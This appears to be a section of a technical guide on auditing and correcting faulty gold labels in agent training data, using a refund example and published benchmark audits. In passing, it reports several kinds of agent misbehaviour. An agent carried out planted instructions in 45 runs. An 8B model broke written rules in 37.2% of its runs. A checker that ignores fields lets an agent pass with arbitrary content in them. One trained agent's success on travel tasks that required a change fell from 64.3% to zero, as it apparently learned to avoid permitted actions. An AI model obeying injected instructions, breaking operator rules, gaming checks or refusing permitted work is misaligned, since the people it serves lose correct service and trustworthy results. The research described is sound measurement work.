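One way to find suspects is to have several models do the task without seeing the stored answer. If they agree with one another but not with the record, a person should look at it. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write a query for every question. Their own system, SALUS, adds 44 simple checks, such as whether a "how many" question has a query that counts something. It then estimates which model to trust for which kind of query, without any human labels. On the 200 random questions, 68 of them faulty, the methods compare as follows:

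| Suspect if | Questions flagged | Really faulty | Share of the 68 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 disagrees with the record | 66 | 51 | 75% |
| Most of the four models disagree | 85 | 60 | 88% |
| SALUS rejects the record | 77 | 62 | 91% |

SALUS costs about 3 cents per question, or $51 for the whole set of 1,534.

These results depend on BIRD's high error rate. Suppose a shop has 1,000 logged outcomes, 50 of them wrong, and the majority vote works as well as it did on BIRD. It would flag 44 wrong outcomes but also 180 correct ones, so only one in five flagged outcomes would be wrong. Deleting everything flagged would remove a fifth of the data.

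The vote misses errors that the models share with the record. In a larger test set, SALUS caught 127 of 134 plainly wrong queries. It caught only 4 of 7 faults that came from inconsistent data, because all four models were querying the same flawed database. If the models misread delivery dates the same way the clerk did, they will all confirm the late refund.

Agreement among models can be very strong evidence against a logged label when the record has a systematic fault. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) describes 303 records from the household simulation ALFWorld in which several containers shared one location and the label named the wrong one. The researchers found the fault by working out every label again from the text. Four strong models had already given the container named in the text 98% to 99% of the time, so a vote among them would have flagged nearly all of these records.

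In the SWE-Gym audit, Zhang and colleagues checked models' judgments by running code. Two models assessed each test, and when either judged that it might reject correct fixes, a coding agent wrote such a fix and ran the test on it. Where the models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's fixes and debated, which cleared 171 of 374 tasks. Two of the researchers then labelled a sample without knowing the verdicts. Both agreed with the verdict on 33 of 45 flagged tests. Of 30 unflagged tests, one researcher objected to 3 and the other to 1. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task. The method suits code because a program can run the alternative fix, whereas running an alternative refund would show only that the tool accepts it.

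### Relabelling without the logged result

A reviewer can also redo the decision, writing down the expected outcome before seeing the logged one to avoid anchoring. A program then compares the two outcomes, and someone else examines the mismatches. Redoing decisions can also reveal ambiguous targets, when two reviewers choose different outcomes that are both acceptable.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a labelling method that a developer could copy. Two models from different companies independently labelled 150 recorded failures, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. The labels distinguish real failures by the agent, errors by the checking program, broken tasks, and cases that the available evidence can't settle. A shop would need the last label for refunds that a manager may have approved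 by telephone.

No study here measures how many wrong outcomes blind relabelling finds in service logs, but reviewers don't always agree. Two doctoral students labelled BIRD questions for Zhou and colleagues with the stored query in front of them, and they agreed on 86% of the questions. Two professors settled the rest. Reviewers who share the clerks' misunderstandings will repeat their mistakes, so people from outside the shop's refund team are a better choice, provided they know the rules.

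The software that stores the new labels can also introduce errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a pipeline that turned reviewers' feedback on contracts into gold labels. When the metadata lacked a certain piece of text, the program recorded "no violation", even if the reviewer's comment described one. An agent that correctly spotted the violation then lost credit. Comparing a few dozen stored labels with the original comments would probably have revealed the problem.

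### Checking gold actions against the domain rules

A program can check the recorded actions against the rules if someone turns the rules into code. For the headphones, it would subtract the delivery date from the refund date and flag any gap over 30 days. Running the program on every record takes little compute, and it applies the rules the same way each time.

Checking gold actions against written rules can turn up few errors. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports that a model turned tau2-bench's airline rules into 16 prohibitions, and a program that checked the 49 state-changing gold actions against them flagged none. The program had to replay the actions in order because one task upgrades a basic-economy ticket before changing the flight, and changing the flight without the upgrade would break a rule. The result suggests that the gold actions follow these 16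 prohibitions, but it is weak evidence that they follow rules that depend on the conversation.

In *PolicyGuard*, Kang and colleagues counted 43 requirements in the same airline rules. Checking 29 of them (67%) requires the conversation or an earlier lookup as well as the details of the action. Someone auditing old records can do some of those lookups, but can't tell from the database whether a customer gave consent.

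The coded rules may also be wrong. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model extract rules from tau2-bench's written instructions, and a second program repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. One candidate blocked every tool, including those for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer. Another rule, from a development domain, would have blocked 95.9% of the relevant calls in successful runs. A developer should therefore test each rule on records known to be sound before using it as a filter.

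Even a tested rule can be stricter than the task. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) reports that a rule program flagged 71 successful runs by an agent whose incoming messages contained planted instructions. The agent had carried out a planted instruction in 45 of those runs, but in the other 26 the program flagged something the user had requested.

### Correcting, widening and rewriting

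For a confirmed late refund, the corrected gold outcome is the starting state, with the order untouched. This repair is right only if the record contains everything the decision depended on. It is also the only repair that corrects the target so that the agent can practice the decision the clerk got wrong.

An ambiguous target needs a set of accepted outcomes, with a reward of 1 for any final state in the set. Listing the outcomes works when there are only two, such as a card refund or store credit, but the list grows quickly when a task contains several independent choices. A program can instead check conditions, such as whether the refund equals the price and goes to either the original card or store credit.

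Accepting additional answers risks accepting wrong ones. In the document benchmark, 208 questions had "not answerable" as the stored answer, and some of them asked how many of something a page contained. Zhang reviewed all 208 and also accepted "none" or "0" for 14 of them, where the page or chart in the question existed and the thing was verifiably absent from it. One candidate for this change passed two rounds of review before an automatic count found that the supposedly empty set had a member. Zhang points out that a wrongly widened answer lets errors through indefinitely, and nothing later reveals them.

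Widening the set of accepted outcomes can also remove the training signal. If reviewers can't agree about the headphones and accept both a refund and a refusal, every sensible attempt gets a reward of 1. All the advantages are then 0, so the agent learns nothing about refunds from the task, even though training on it takes as much compute as before.

Checking only the fields that matter is one way of widening what the program accepts. Ignoring timestamps is harmless, and ignoring the cancellation reason would have fixed several tau-bench tasks. But an agent can write anything in an ignored field and still pass. If the program ignores the card number to allow for store credit, it also accepts a refund to a stranger's card. The program should still require that no other record has changed.

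A developer can instead rewrite the request so that only one outcome is right. Zhang did this for 38 questions and found that a clarification can create a new ambiguity. In one question, it was unclear whether a company's "total debt" included leases. Adding "all debt plus all lease liabilities" settled that but made it unclear whether to include $41 million of borrowings mentioned only in a note. The final version names the balance sheet lines.

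Rewriting the request often fails for coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues tried to repair 588 SWE-Gym tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description, and 184 passed all the checks, which included a search for hints that gave away the solution. On 154 of those 184 tasks, measured before and after the repair, the model succeeded on an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight, compared with no change on 92 unrepaired tasks. But an agent that trains only on complete requests gets no practice at asking a customer what is missing.

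When a rule is unclear, like the one behind the upgraded basic-economy ticket, it is better to fix the rule. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined the changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks in tau3-bench. For seven tasks with unclear rules, the maintainers changed the customer's instructions or the gold actions instead of the rules. As a result, the correct outcome under the same clause is to allow a workaround in one task and refuse it in another. Real customers won't supply the instructions that distinguish these two cases.

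### Dropping and down-weighting

Dropping a record is the right choice when nobody can establish what should have happened. In *GameDevBench* (2026), a repair should take 5 to 15 minutes, and annotators may set aside a task as blocked if it needs longer. *OpenClawBench* (2026) keeps its unresolved records but excludes them from training by default, so that a later review can restore them.

Dropping records with wrong outcomes removes a larger share of the hard cases than of the easy ones. Among 100 requests from the earlier example, clerks wrongly paid 12 of the 20 customers who pleaded and 8 of the 80 others. Dropping the 20 wrong refunds leaves 80 correct refusals, only 8 of which involve pleading. The share of training examples with pleading customers therefore falls from 20% to 10%, whereas correcting the 20 records would have kept it at 20%.

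Some routine filters make this worse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checks in which the stored solution must score 1 and doing nothing must score 0. The first check is sound, although a failure may come from the test machine. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues found that the reference solution failed its own tests on 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, and they treated these failures as setup problems. The second check is dangerous for service logs because, when the right outcome is a refusal, doing nothing leaves the database in the right state and the check deletes the task. It would remove every correct refusal of a late refund and keep the refunds paid by mistake. A developer can avoid this by also requiring the agent to look up the delivery date and explain the limit to score 1.

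Down-weighting is a compromise for suspect outcomes that nobody has time to check. In a choice between paying and refusing, wrong targets cancel right ones, so if a share c of similar tasks has wrong targets, the net push towards the right action is proportional to 1 − 2c. About 20% of the outcomes flagged by the vote in the shop above are wrong, which gives a push of 0.6, so they are still worth using at a lower weight. At the 71% found among flagged BIRD questions, the push would be negative, and dropping them would be better. In GRPO, the weight has to multiply the advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels any weight on the reward.

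### Correcting the reward for a known error rate

Two works from 2025 leave the targets alone and adjust training for the expected number of errors. Let ρ₀ be the chance that a wrong attempt earns the reward and ρ₁ the chance that a correct attempt doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* replaces the observed reward r with

r̂ = (r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

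With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. A correct attempt then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong attempt averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, so on average the correction restores the true reward.

A second version changes the update instead. It multiplies the gradient of a rewarded attempt by ρ₁ and that of an unrewarded attempt by ρ₁ − 1. These factors are +0.2 and −0.8 here. The average update then points in the right direction, and a developer needs to know only ρ₁. The researchers estimated ρ₁ during training by sending a random share of rejected answers to a second model. On mathematics problems, this raised four models' average scores by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points compared with using the uncorrected checker.

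Neither correction works if a developer simply feeds it into GRPO, which cancels it by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's spread. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides by an estimate of the spread that error-free rewards would have had. It also applies the correction to Dr. GRPO, which needs no such estimate. With one faulty reward model, the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics from 52.5% to 59.2%. The gains on programming were 1.5 points and 0.1 points.

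These methods can't find a fixed wrong target, because they use the same error rates for every task. Suppose 4.1% of the gold outcomes are wrong and a developer sets both rates to 0.041. On the headphones task, the late refund then gets a reward of 1.045 and the refusal gets −0.045. The correction has widened the gap between them from 1 to 1.09, which slightly strengthens the training signal towards the wrong action.

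The formula would work with the right rates for this one task. Both ρ₀ and ρ₁ are 1 here, so r̂ = 1 − r, which reverses the reward. But a developer who knows these rates already knows that the target is wrong and could correct it directly. Both works also assume that ρ₀ + ρ₁ is less than 1, which excludes this case.

In the first paper, the corrections still helped a good deal when errors depended on the answer's format. But a correct answer in that test could earn the reward in one format and miss it in another, whereas refusing the late refund never earns it. Estimating the error rates also takes labelled data. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 1,494 examples with known answers to do this, and a shop that had checked that many outcomes could have corrected the wrong ones. Reward corrections are better suited to errors that remain after cleaning and vary between attempts, such as those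 of a model judge.

### Training on cleaned, filtered and original tasks

The SWE-Gym audit includes the most direct comparison of cleaning with filtering, which takes less work. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on different sets of 512 tasks, three times per set. The original and audited sets had the same mix of difficulty. For the filtered set, they replaced the 77 original tasks that the model never solved with tasks it sometimes solved.

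| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 |

Averaged over the two benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. The ranking of the original and filtered sets is less certain because it depends on one poor run.

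The filter did little because the faulty tasks it removed hardly affected training. Only groups of attempts with unequal rewards change the model. Tasks that rejected correct fixes and that the model never solved made up 11.1% of all groups in the original set, but only 0.9% of the groups with unequal rewards. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the groups with unequal rewards before filtering and 19.9% after. The filtered set also produced the highest training rewards, so a developer who chose by reward would have picked the wrong set.

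Only 42 of the audited tasks had a rewritten description, so the experiment mostly measures the effect of replacing faulty tasks rather than repairing them. The extra tests, which reject some wrong fixes that used to pass, made no clear difference, but the benchmarks' own tests may accept the same wrong fixes and so could miss an improvement. The faults in this audit were mainly tests that reject good work, so for plainly wrong answers the closest comparison is still Zhu and Kang's experiment with original and corrected BIRD examples.

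Yu compared removing rule-breaking runs from the training data with using them as negative examples. An 8-billion-parameter model attempted tasks in banking, travel and office work, and 37.2% of its runs on new tasks broke a written rule. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs reduced the share to 30.8%. Removing successful runs that broke a rule before fine-tuning reduced it only to 28.8%, because most successful runs were already clean. Yu then trained the model to prefer a compliant run to one that broke a rule, cutting off the bad run at the forbidden action, and the share fell to 10.3%. When the bad examples were instead failed runs that broke no rule, the share was 31.9%.

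It may therefore be more useful to keep a confirmed late refund as an example of what not to do than to delete it. But the agent may learn to avoid refunds altogether. In one of Yu's runs, success on travel tasks that required a change, such as a booking, fell from 64.3% to zero. Yu found that the method works best when the same action appears in both permitted and forbidden situations, so a shop that uses forbidden refunds as bad examples should also include plenty of refunds that customers requested in time.
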